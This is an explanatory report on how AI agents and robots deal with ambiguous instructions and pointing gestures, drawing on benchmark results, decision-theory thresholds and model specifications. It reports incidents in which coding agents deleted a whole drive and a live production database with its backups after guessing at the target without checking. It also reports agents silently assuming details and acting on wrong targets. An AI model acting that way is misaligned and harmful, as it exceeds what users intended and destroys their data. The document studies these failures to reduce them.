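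Training may improve a model's stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues gave a model a reward of 1 − (c − C)², where c is the confidence it states and C is a target value. C is 1 at the centre of the correct element, falls towards its edges and is 0 outside it. This discourages high confidence in clicks that miss. But if C is 0.6 near the edge of a button, the reward there is highest when the model states 60% confidence, even if the click is certain to be correct. The trained confidence can therefore help rank clicks from safer to riskier, but it is not calibrated, and Zhang and colleagues don't present it as a probability.

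### When the words leave details out

An agent can find every element correctly and still do the wrong thing. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied this on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks that checks results automatically. They had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions for 361 tasks to add requirements that the checking program tested but the original left out, such as a file name or location. They corrected 25 of the rewrites by hand, because 20 had made the task impossible and five had given away the answer.

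The researchers ran each task three times. They also let the agent retry up to five times, either telling it only that it had failed or having a simulated user explain what was wrong. The table shows the average success rates.

| Agent's model | Original instruction | Clarified instruction | Retry, told only that it failed | Retry, told what was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 64.5% | 73.0% |
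| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 62.3% | 72.7% |

Clarification also made the agents more consistent. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 67% for Claude and from 36% to 38% for Kimi.

In one task, the user asks the agent to add a note "APP" to a slide and make the background purple. Kimi added a comment to the slide, but the user meant the speaker notes, which appear in a separate pane below it. Kimi corrected the mistake after the simulated user pointed it out. In another task, GPT-5 made Times New Roman the default font for the open document, but the user wanted it for all new documents.

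These gains probably overstate the effect of ambiguity, because some of the extra information did more than settle what the user meant. One clarified instruction gave the agent the URL of a web page it would otherwise have had to find. Another changed a request for five addresses to three, because a faulty checking program accepted only three. In a third task, Claude turned off "Dim screen when inactive", exactly as the user had asked, and failed because the checking program looked at a different setting.

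None of these instructions involved a gesture, so we can only infer how the results apply to pointing. Pointing would probably have helped with the slide, because a user who clicked in the notes pane and said "add 'APP' here" would have left little doubt about where the text should go. It would have helped less with the font, since a user can point at a document but can't point at the ones they will write later. Agents that guess missing details in text tasks have the same difficulty. In an extreme case from *AmbiBench* (2026), AutoGLM, a phone agent that can't ask questions, completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones.

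### Letting the user pick the element

In May 2026, Google DeepMind demonstrated a mouse pointer connected to its Gemini model. According to The Decoder's *From Prompt to Pointer Engineering*, the pointer captures the visual and semantic context around the cursor, so users can say things like "Fix this" or "Move that here". The system turns pixels into what DeepMind calls "structured entities", such as places, dates or objects. This should help with deferred reference, because the agent can then add a date shown on the screen to a calendar.

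Google released two demonstrations, one for editing an image and one for finding places on a map. HotHardware's *Google DeepMind Launches Interactive AI Magic Pointer Demos* also describes Magic Pointer, a planned feature of Google's Googlebook laptops. Users activate it by wiggling the cursor. Unlike an ordinary resting cursor, the wiggle signals that the user wants the agent's attention.

PC Gamer's *'What if behind the pointer, there was an AI model'* quotes a DeepMind statement saying the pointer understands "the specific word, image, or code block" the user needs help with. But the cursor's position alone can't show whether the user means a word or the code block around it.

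Selecting something makes the meaning of "this" clearer. Many code editors let programmers select lines and attach them to a request, which marks exactly where the target starts and ends. Browsers' developer tools have an element picker that outlines whatever is under the cursor, so the user can see whether a click will choose the icon, the button or the toolbar.

Even when a user picks out a single item, they may mean that item or every item of its kind, as with the sample plates in Nunberg's shop. On a shopping site, the same code often produces every "Buy" button. If a programmer picks one and says "make this green", the agent still doesn't know whether the others should change too.

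## What wrong guesses and needless questions cost

An agent that can't tell whether the programmer means one "Buy" button or all of them can either guess or ask. If it guesses wrong, the programmer has to take time to notice and undo the mistake, and some of the damage may be permanent. Asking interrupts the programmer, needlessly if the meaning was already clear enough.

### When the agent acts on the wrong thing

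A user who is watching can correct many wrong guesses quickly. If a robot reaches for the wrong cup, the user says "no, the other one" and loses a few seconds. Mistakes on a screen can be harder to spot. If an agent deletes row 14 instead of row 15, the spreadsheet still looks fine, and the user may not find out until a total is wrong weeks later.

In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) treat discovering an error and recovering from it as separate design problems. Their list of design considerations also includes requests that match several elements on the screen. They checked the list in sessions where 20 people used an agent that was actually operated by a researcher.

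Some mistakes can't be undone. In November 2025, a developer asked the agent in Antigravity, Google's coding program, to clear a project's cache. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026), the agent deleted the entire D: drive instead of the intended folder, and the user said attempts to recover the files largely failed. The account comes from the user, and Google said it was investigating. If the folder was on that drive, the agent had the right location but deleted far too much.

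In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. It was supposed to be working in staging, a test copy of the live system. It deleted the company's live database and all the backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent's explanation, quoted by Tom's Hardware, was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. A model's explanation of its actions isn't very reliable, but this one fits what happened.

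Other wrong guesses do harm without destroying anything. In an example from *Just Do It!?* (2025), a user asks an agent to share some notes with someone they barely know, but doesn't say how much access to give. The GPT-4.1 agent leaves the setting on "Full Access". The user can change the setting later, but by then the other person may have read or edited the notes.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible. If these were spread evenly, an agent that takes ten actions per instruction would do something irreversible in about one instruction out of 13.

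### Why a confident mistake is worse

A user can't check everything an agent does, so they need some indication of where to look. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits and gets ten wrong. If it marks 20 edits as uncertain, including eight of the wrong ones, the user can find those eight by checking only the marked edits. If the agent presents all 100 with the same confidence, checking 20 at random will find only two mistakes on average, and the user would have to check about 80 to find eight.

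This works only if the edits the agent marks as uncertain are more likely to be wrong than the rest, since marking every edit is no more useful than marking none.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. The agents rarely signalled uncertainty, and users typically found errors only when they inspected the output. A mistake can grow in the meantime. For example, an agent that renames the wrong file may then update every link to it, and the user has to undo those changes too.

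### How often agents guess

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, took 750 programming problems and made each one unclear in three ways: by leaving out the goal, by leaving out a necessary detail, or by replacing a precise term with a vague one. They tested eleven models and coding agents, which they told to ask about anything unclear and not to guess. They describe three ways the agents failed, which can be illustrated by a user who points at a shelf of cups and says "put these away".

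The agent may silently assume a detail, for example that "away" means the dishwasher. Li and colleagues report that this was the most common failure when the agent had only one reply, though they don't give counts. The agent may also ask a question too general to help, such as "Can you provide more details?" Or it may invent a constraint, for example that the user means only the dirty cups. If the agent states that constraint, the user at least has a chance to object.

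In a separate test, GPT-4o solved 89.0% of the problems after clarification but only 8.9% from the unclear versions. The gap is large partly because some unclear versions make it almost impossible to guess what the user wants. One says only that the user has a list of integers and wants a function to "process them". GPT-4o is also an old model, but a newer one couldn't reliably guess that the user wants the sum of the even numbers either.

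In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4 Pro. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands. The 48 tasks included setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. For each task, they made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Context, which covers details such as which file or data source to use, is the closest of the three to the target of a gesture. Constraints are rules about what the agent may do. The table shows average results over 20,160 runs.

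| Instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Missing constraints are the most worrying case because the agents finished as many tasks as usual, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would see nothing wrong. The 0.0% score is harsh, since an agent can follow an unstated rule only by luck or by asking first. But people often leave out such rules. Someone who points at a pile of papers and says "clear these" may not think to mention that the passport underneath has to stay.

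The agents also used 69% more tokens (the units of text that models process) when the context was ambiguous than when the instructions were complete. Huang and colleagues suggest that the extra effort went into finding and comparing possible data sources.

The agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of the unclear runs in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. Nobody answered these questions, so an agent that asked and waited was scored as failing. To estimate the effect of answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result for complete instructions. In this estimate, success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals and from 19.4% to 29.1% for missing context, but only to 3.2% for missing constraints. NullClaw went from 2.3 points behind the Codex harness to 6.4 points ahead. A benchmark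 that leaves questions unanswered can therefore underrate agents that ask them.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the closest equivalent in text to an unclear pointing gesture. They gave agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting an old branch of a project or restarting a service, and varied only how the target was described, from its exact name to vaguer phrases like "the old one" that fitted several candidates. When the target had its full name, the agent affected something it shouldn't have in 9.6% of the runs in which it acted. With the vaguest descriptions, this rose to 75.1%, about the error rate expected from choosing at random among four candidates.

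The agents became a little more hesitant as the target got vaguer, but they barely reacted to the stakes. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained, and in 64.0% when it would have affected a shared or live system. Ji and colleagues point out that higher stakes signal danger but don't show that any particular fact is missing, so the agents may have had no reason to ask when the stakes were higher. An agent therefore needs a reason to be careful with high-stakes actions that doesn't depend on doubt about the target.

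Agents differed greatly in how often they asked. DeepSeek-V4 in the OpenCode harness asked in 1.7% of runs, compared with 44.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. DeepSeek did exactly the right thing more often (36.8% of all runs, compared with 21.4%), but it also acted on the wrong target more often (31.8%, compared with 13.1%). If the agent is deleting things, a success rate about 15 points higher doesn't make up for a wrong-target rate about 19 points higher.

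The harness also affects how often a model asks the user a question. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because the Codex harness gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user. If they are right, designers can get a model to ask more often without retraining it.

### From typed instructions to gestures

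All three benchmarks use typed instructions, so any conclusion about gestures is an inference. Some of the findings probably carry over, because "the old one" and a finger aimed at three jars leave an agent with much the same problem. A model that silently picks one branch out of several will probably also pick a jar without asking.

The rates are less likely to carry over. The researchers made these instructions unclear on purpose, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary instructions lead to mistakes. A gesture also usually narrows the candidates, whereas some of the typed instructions leave out the crucial information. And someone who has just pointed at something is often still there to say "stop", while the agents in these tests worked with nobody watching.

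A misread gesture could be harder to notice than an ambiguous phrase. An agent that hears "the old one" can tell that a name is missing, but a robot that misreads the direction of a finger may see one obvious candidate and have no reason to ask. In He and colleagues' simulated searches, robots that trusted a wrong gesture succeeded much less often than robots with no instruction.

### What happens in everyday use

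Data from deployed agents also comes mainly from coding, where users type. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, where a turn is one request and the agent's response to it. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. After about 46% of turns, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure, which is about 15 times as often as the agent asked for clarification.

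Questions wouldn't have prevented all of those objections, because many were probably about ordinary bugs. Only 59.4% of the code the agents wrote ended up in what users saved to their projects, and questions wouldn't have prevented all of that waste either. Still, at 3%, there seems to be room for more questions.

In Anthropic's own data, by contrast, Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues were surprised by how much lower their figure was. Their users were open-source developers who had agreed to publish their sessions, and the two teams may also have counted different things as questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete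 request.

Users adapt to an agent's mistakes as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions and interrupt it in about 5% of turns. Experienced users do so in more than 40% of sessions and interrupt it in about 9% of turns. They seem to give the agent more freedom and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

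Beginners are more likely to give up when a session runs into trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that 19% of novices' troubled sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. This matters for gestures because pointing is especially useful to people who don't know what a thing is called, and they may also be the least able to work out what the agent misunderstood.

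### What a needless question costs

A question takes time to read and answer, and a badly planned series of questions takes more. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing details, averaging 1.5 turns per detail, while Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and averaged 2.4. Told to "organize" a list by its ID numbers, GPT5-Coder immediately asked whether this meant sorting, and in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked how the items were structured and needed three turns to get to the order.

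A question can also introduce an error. Suppose a robot is 99% sure that the user means the left of two cups but asks anyway, and the user, as in the earlier example, gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. If the robot obeys the answer, it will take the wrong cup 5% of the time, instead of 1% without asking. If it combines the answer with what it already believed, a "no" lowers its confidence in the left cup only to about 84%. It should still take the left cup, so the question doesn't change its choice, and the user sees the robot ignore their answer.

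General questions carry a similar risk. When an agent in Li and colleagues' tests asked a question that didn't match a missing detail, the simulated user replied that it had no specific requirements and that the agent should follow standard practice. A real user who can't see what is unclear might well answer similarly. The agent would have permission to guess but no new information, and might proceed more confidently.

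Users who are questioned repeatedly may also stop reading the questions. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic has introduced a more automatic mode in response to what it calls approval fatigue. The 93% doesn't prove that users approve without thinking, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. But a user who approves nearly every request has little reason to read the next one closely, and may miss that it names the wrong folder.

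Users can also turn the questions off, but then they lose the important ones too. The developer who lost the D: drive was using Antigravity's Turbo mode, and TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that the agent wiped the drive without asking for confirmation. Anthropic warns that some of Claude Code's questions may not be needed but doesn't estimate how many, so it is hard to tell how much unnecessary questions contribute to users approving everything automatically.

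## Deciding whether to act, show the target first or ask

An agent can weigh a question against a wrong guess if it measures both on the same scale, such as seconds of the user's time. Suppose the user's answer would settle which target they mean. The question then costs the same whether or not the agent's best guess was right, while acting without asking costs nothing extra if the guess was right and may cost a lot if it was wrong. So the agent should ask when

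chance of error × loss from an error > cost of the question

If p is the agent's confidence in its best guess, L is the loss from acting on the wrong target instead of the right one, and c is the loss from asking a question, the agent should ask when (1 − p) × L > c. Equivalently, it should ask when p is below the ask threshold, 1 − c/L.

The approach comes from decision theory. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied it to software that offers help the user may not want.

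### The threshold for two cups

*Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback* (Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, 2017) describes FETCH-POMDP, a model for a robot that hands people objects. The robot receives +10 for the right object, −12.5 for a wrong one, −6 for asking a question and −1 for each step it waits. A wrong object therefore scores 22.5 less than the right one, which puts the ask threshold at 1 − 6/22.5, or about 0.73.

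In the two-cup example, the user pointed nearer to the left cup but asked for the empty one, which left the robot 60% confident in the right cup. If it takes that cup, its expected score is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12.5 = 1 point. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it scores 10 − 6 = 4 points, so it should ask. With the gesture alone, it was 73% confident in the left cup, almost exactly at the threshold, so asking would have made little difference to its expected score.

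If taking the wrong cup scored −100 instead, perhaps because the robot was about to throw it in the bin, the loss would be 110 and the threshold would rise to about 0.95.

These thresholds are only as reliable as the scores used to calculate them. Whitney and colleagues started from the number of seconds each action took, then adjusted the scores in simulations and a small pilot study until the robot was fast and accurate. They didn't measure how much a question annoys people, and someone carrying a hot pan would probably set the penalty for asking well above 6.

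The threshold for acting also depends on how many questions the robot may need to ask. With two cups, either answer to "this one?" identifies the target. With three, a "no" still leaves two cups. If the robot can only ask about one cup at a time and the two less likely cups are equally likely, it is then at 50–50 and has to ask again. Allowing for that second question lowers the threshold from 0.73 to about 0.64. A robot that is 70% sure of its best guess should therefore ask if there is one alternative but act if there are two. The chance of error from acting is the same in both cases, but with two alternatives the robot may have to ask twice.

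An overconfident agent will get the comparison wrong even if the designer has chosen the penalties well. For example, a robot might report 95% confidence but be right only 70% of the time. If a wrong cup scores −100, the robot calculates an average of 4.5 points for acting and 4 for asking, so it acts, but acting really averages −23 points.

### When to do nothing

It may also be unclear whether the user gave an instruction at all, as when a hand drifts towards a cup during a conversation. Horvitz addressed this kind of uncertainty in LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's Outlook email software. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something in response. It learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, it did nothing, asked the user or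 opened the calendar without asking.

A designer sets the boundaries between these choices by rating how good each outcome would be for the user. Here are possible ratings for the drifting hand, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Robot's choice | User wants the cup moved | User wants nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Move the cup | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the cup moved, moving it has an expected value of p, asking has 0.7 + 0.1p, and doing nothing has 1 − 0.6p. The robot picks the option with the highest expected value. With these ratings, it should do nothing when p is below about 0.43, ask when p is between 0.43 and 0.78, and move the cup when p is above 0.78.

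The boundaries depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. He also notes that a user in a hurry loses more if the program does nothing, which lowers the threshold. Questions are also more annoying to someone who is concentrating. If the rating for an unwanted question falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the robot should ask only between about 0.56 and 0.71.

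Waiting a little can also help. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with longer messages before LookOut offered to help. A robot that asks "this one?" halfway through a gesture may interrupt the words that would have answered its question.

LookOut let users change the ratings or set the two thresholds directly. Most people would find it easier to choose between "ask me more" and "ask me less" than to rate six outcomes, and the agent could still use that choice to decide when to ask.

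### Asking only when unsure

Whitney and colleagues tested selective questions with 16 people and a Baxter, a two-armed robot. The table in front of the robot held two identical bowls, two identical markers and two identical spoons. Each person used speech and pointing to request items 54 times, 18 times under each of three policies. Under one policy, the robot never asked questions. Under another, it always asked at least one question and kept asking until its confidence reached 95%. Under the third, FETCH-POMDP looked a couple of steps ahead and asked only when it predicted that asking would lead to a better score. The robot asked by pointing at an item and saying "this one?"

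Half the participants had a clear layout, standing 1.22 m from items placed 45 cm apart. The other half had an ambiguous layout, standing 3.2 m from items placed 15 cm apart, with identical items side by side. From where they stood, neighbouring items were less than 3° apart. FETCH-POMDP assumes that pointing errors have a spread of about 8.6°, so a gesture aimed straight at one item would favour it over its neighbour by only about 1.05 to 1. In the clear layout, neighbouring items were roughly 20° apart, and the same gesture would favour the intended item by about 16 to 1.

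In the ambiguous layout, the robot that asked selectively was 11.1% more accurate than the one that never asked. It took 0.59 seconds longer on average, though that difference could be due to chance. The robot that always asked took another 1.05 seconds and was slightly less accurate than the selective one, though the accuracy difference could also be due to chance. In the clear layout, all three policies were more than 97% accurate, and always asking took 3.28 seconds longer than asking selectively.

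Only eight people used the ambiguous layout, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But each person tried all three policies, which makes the comparison more reliable than one between different groups.

Whitney and colleagues expected the robot that always asked questions to be the most accurate, but it was not. They attribute this to the speech recogniser, which repeatedly misheard "yes" as "hand", so each extra question added another chance of error.

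In the clear layout, the robot that never asked was occasionally unsure and could only wait for more evidence. The user didn't realise it needed any, so both waited. An agent that waits because it is unsure should at least show its uncertainty.

The questions also gave some users the wrong idea of what the robot could do. Six of the 16 thought it understood phrases such as "to the left of the bowl". It didn't, but its questions compensated well enough that these users couldn't tell.

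### When the answer may be wrong

FETCH-POMDP assumes that users who answer are right 99% of the time, which was probably optimistic given how often the recogniser misheard "yes". If answers are right with probability q, a question about two cups raises the chance of success from p to q, and the threshold becomes q − c/L. If answers are right 95% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.73 to about 0.68.

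Mistaken answers matter much more when the stakes are high. Suppose the robot from the earlier example is 60% confident and would score −100 for binning the wrong cup. If answers are right 99% of the time, asking and then acting averages 2.9 points. If they are right 95% of the time, it averages −1.5, and the robot would do better to leave both cups where they are.

For dangerous actions, the agent needs a more reliable answer than a single spoken "yes". It could ask the user to tap the target on a screen, or to confirm after the robot has picked up the cup and held it out.

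### When the likeliest reading is the wrong choice

So far, every wrong guess has had the same loss. But suppose a user points at a line in an open file and says "delete this". The agent gives a probability of 0.6 to the file and 0.4 to the line. If it deletes the file and the user meant the line, the loss is 100. If it deletes the line and the user meant the file, the loss is 1, because the user only has to repeat the request.

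| Agent's choice | Chance of being wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the file | 0.4 | 100 | 40 |
| Delete the line | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The agent should prefer to delete the line, even though that probably isn't what the user wants. Deleting the file is better only when the agent is more than 99% sure that the user means the file.

This also changes when the agent should ask. It should compare the loss from asking a question with the expected loss of its best action, which may not fit the most likely reading. Here the best action has an expected loss of 0.6. If the loss from asking is 6, the agent should delete the line without asking, even though its confidence is only 0.4. If the loss from asking is 0.5, it should ask.

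The loss of 1 holds only if the user sees the line disappear. If they leave believing that a confidential file is gone, deleting only the line may be the more harmful mistake. Choosing the smaller action by default could also become tiresome for someone who deletes files all day. After a few corrections, the agent should raise both its probability that the user means the file and its estimate of how much another needless step would bother them.

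The same reasoning applies to the cups. In the original example, the robot was 80% sure that "away" meant the sink. If it were instead 80% sure that "away" meant the bin, it could still have a good reason to choose the sink, because a user can get a cup back more easily from the sink than after the rubbish has been collected.

### Showing the target first

Instead of asking, the agent can preview its target, for instance by highlighting the cup or paragraph it is about to act on, and go ahead unless the user objects. The user doesn't have to do anything if the target is right, but if they don't look at the preview, the agent may act on the wrong one.

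The expected loss from a preview is the loss from the short delay plus the chance of error times the average loss from an error. If the user notices a wrong target, they have to correct it. If they don't, the agent acts on it. Suppose the delay has a loss of 1, a correction has a loss of 6, and users notice 90% of wrong targets. If acting on a wrong target has a loss of 22.5, as in FETCH-POMDP, the average loss from a wrong preview is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 22.5 = 7.65. At a confidence of 0.60, the expected loss is then 1 + 0.4 × 7.65, or about 4.1, for a preview, compared with 6 for a question and 0.4 × 22.5 = 9 for acting at once.

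So for this robot, asking is better than acting, but showing the user which cup it has chosen is better still. The next table gives the best option at each level of confidence, assuming two candidates and a user who answers questions reliably.

| Loss from an error | Ask | Preview | Act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | Never | 0.50 to 0.93 | Above 0.93 |
| 110 | Below 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.99 | Above 0.99 |

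The figure of 90% is my assumption's weak point in any real design, because it depends on where the user is looking.

If users notice only half of the wrong targets, the expected loss from a preview at 0.60 rises to 6.7, and the robot should ask instead. Previewing is better than asking only if users notice more than about 61% of wrong targets. They will probably exceed that rate when the target is highlighted on a screen they are already editing, but will fall below it when a robot holds up a cup behind their back.

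A preview also has to show what is in doubt. An outline around a spreadsheet cell looks the same whether the agent is about to delete the cell's contents or the whole row. If it is unclear how much the user wants to delete, the agent should shade everything that would disappear. If an icon could stand for a file or a shortcut to it, the agent has to name the one it means.

Horvitz's LookOut went further and previewed the result. It filled in the date, time and subject of an appointment, then left the user to edit and save it. Even when it guessed wrong, it had usually opened the calendar near the right place, so the user had less to do. An editing program can also preview an edit by showing the changed paragraph beside the original.

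### Starting with a step the user can undo

An agent can also make errors less harmful instead of less likely. If it moves a file to the recycle bin instead of deleting it permanently, a wrong guess might lose the user a minute rather than a week's work. With two candidates, the best guess is wrong at most half the time, so a question with a penalty of 6 is never worth asking if the penalty for an error is less than 12. Making an action reversible can therefore remove the need to ask.

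Choosing a reversible action helps only if the user notices a mistake in time. If they empty the recycle bin every evening, they can recover a wrongly deleted file only until then. A deleted spreadsheet row is easy to restore for a few minutes, but much harder after other people have edited the sheet. Some actions have no reversible version, but the agent can often do a reversible first part, such as writing an email and leaving it as a draft.

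The robot can also start with steps that every interpretation shares. Both cups are on the same table, so it can go there before deciding between them, and it may not need to ask once it arrives. Brown University's *Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback* describes a demonstration in which the FETCH-POMDP robot picks the right object at once when the user is close, and asks when the user is farther away and the gesture is more ambiguous.

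When a program is unsure, Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. An agent that can't tell which paragraph a user pointed at could scroll to the right section and wait.

### When nobody answers

If a user gives an instruction and leaves the room, or starts a long task on a computer and goes to bed, the agent has to choose between acting on its best guess and leaving the job undone. Suppose leaving both cups alone scores 0. With FETCH-POMDP's original scores, the robot should take a cup if it is more than 56% sure it is the right one. If a wrong cup scores −100 instead, the robot needs to be more than 91% sure. A robot that is 60% sure should therefore take the cup under the original scores but leave both cups if a mistake scores −100.

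While waiting for the user's answer, the agent can finish the parts of the task that don't depend on that answer, prepare the rest and leave the question where the user will see it.

The agent should not treat silence as a yes. If it shows the target and then acts after five seconds unless the user objects, a user who has left cannot catch a wrong target. The preview is then worse than acting at once, because it adds a delay and prevents no mistakes. For anything hard to undo, the agent should wait until the user actively confirms.

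LookOut treated silence as a sign that the user was busy. If the user didn't answer its question after a wait, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when it estimated that the user was more likely to want help, or when it heard something like "hmm". That suited an optional service, but a robot that the user has clearly asked to do something should keep the question open instead of dropping the job.

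### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's introduction to the version of 29 October 2026, says models should use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new version requires models to state their assumption or ask, instead of deciding silently, when something is unclear or sensitive or an action would be costly. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if the bank details on a bill have changed.

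The bank example fits the ask threshold well. If a bill is for €5,000 and the user's time to answer is worth €1, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistaken payment is above 0.02%. But almost any other rule would also lead the agent to ask. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples are this easy and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

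Cases are harder when the target is unclear but a mistake would cause little loss, or when the target is clear but a mistake would cause a large one. The ask threshold multiplies the chance of error by the loss, so a small enough value for either can make a question unnecessary. If asking were the only option, a rule that applied whenever the target was unclear *or* the potential loss was large would lead to too many questions. The rule is much more reasonable if the agent can state its assumption instead, since hearing "I've taken the left cup" takes the user very little effort. If the user can't reverse the action, the agent has to state the assumption before acting, as a preview.

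Mowshowitz also reports that a model facing an ambiguous question should address every plausible reading if it can. This is good advice for written answers and for some gestures. A robot that can't tell which of two screwdrivers the user wants can bring both. The advice fails for deletion, because covering both readings would mean deleting both items.

An earlier version of the Spec, from October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), had an example closer to an unclear gesture, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To prevent this, the assistant was supposed to identify actions that were "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and ask where appropriate. This test is useful for the file and the line, because the right action depends on the assumption and one of the mistakes is serious. The same version separated misunderstanding the task from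 making an error while carrying it out. The new version groups both under failures that originate with the model, though Mowshowitz would have preferred to keep them apart. The distinction matters when an agent is deciding whether to ask, because a robot can find out which cup to take by asking, but asking won't keep it from dropping the cup.

Under the new version, models should also treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. When applying the ask threshold, an agent therefore may not lower its estimate of the loss just because it suspects that nothing real is at stake. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test copy.

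*ADEPTS*, a set of design principles for agents by researchers at Meta (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), has a stricter rule, that an agent should clarify and confirm "whenever uncertainty could alter the outcome". Taken literally, this would make a robot ask which of two cups a person meant even when it was 99% sure. The expected loss from acting would be 0.225, and the loss from asking would be about 27 times as large. Another *ADEPTS* principle softens this by having agents learn users' preferences, so that they delay a task to ask only when strictly necessary.

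Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models with the Model Spec's rules of action. A model that relies on character has to weigh the downsides case by case, so its behaviour is a better test than its guidelines of whether it follows the ask threshold. The evidence is mixed. Claude Code asks more often on complex tasks, which fits the threshold if those tasks leave more room for error. But the agents that Ji and colleagues tested, which included a Claude model, barely reacted to the stakes. An agent that followed the threshold would have asked noticeably more often when a mistake could spread.

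## Asking a question that settles the target

Once an agent decides to ask, it needs a question whose answer will narrow down the target. "Which one do you mean?" may only get the reply "that one". The agent can compare questions by calculating how much it expects to learn from each, as long as it allows for mistakes in people's answers.

### Measuring a question in bits

The usual measure of an agent's uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

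H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each candidate, and the sum covers all of them. Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and a target that is certain has 0. The expected information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, weighting each possible answer by its probability. *Toward Information Theoretic Human-Robot Dialog*, by Tellex, Thaker and colleagues, described an early strategy of this kind for choosing a robot's clarifying questions.

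Suppose a user points towards two red cups and two white ones, and the gesture fits all four equally well. If the robot asks "Is it a red one?", either answer leaves two cups, so the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1 and the question yields 1 bit. If the robot instead points at one cup and asks "This one?", the chance of a yes is one in four, and a yes leaves no uncertainty. A no leaves three cups, with an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so this question yields 0.81 bits.

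The two approaches are closer than these figures suggest. Asking about the colour and then about one of the two remaining cups always takes two questions. Pointing at one cup at a time takes 2.25 on average, because the user sometimes says yes to the first cup. If the robot can ask only once before choosing, it has a 50% chance of being right either way. It guesses between two cups after the colour question, while after "this one?" it is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three, which gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5.

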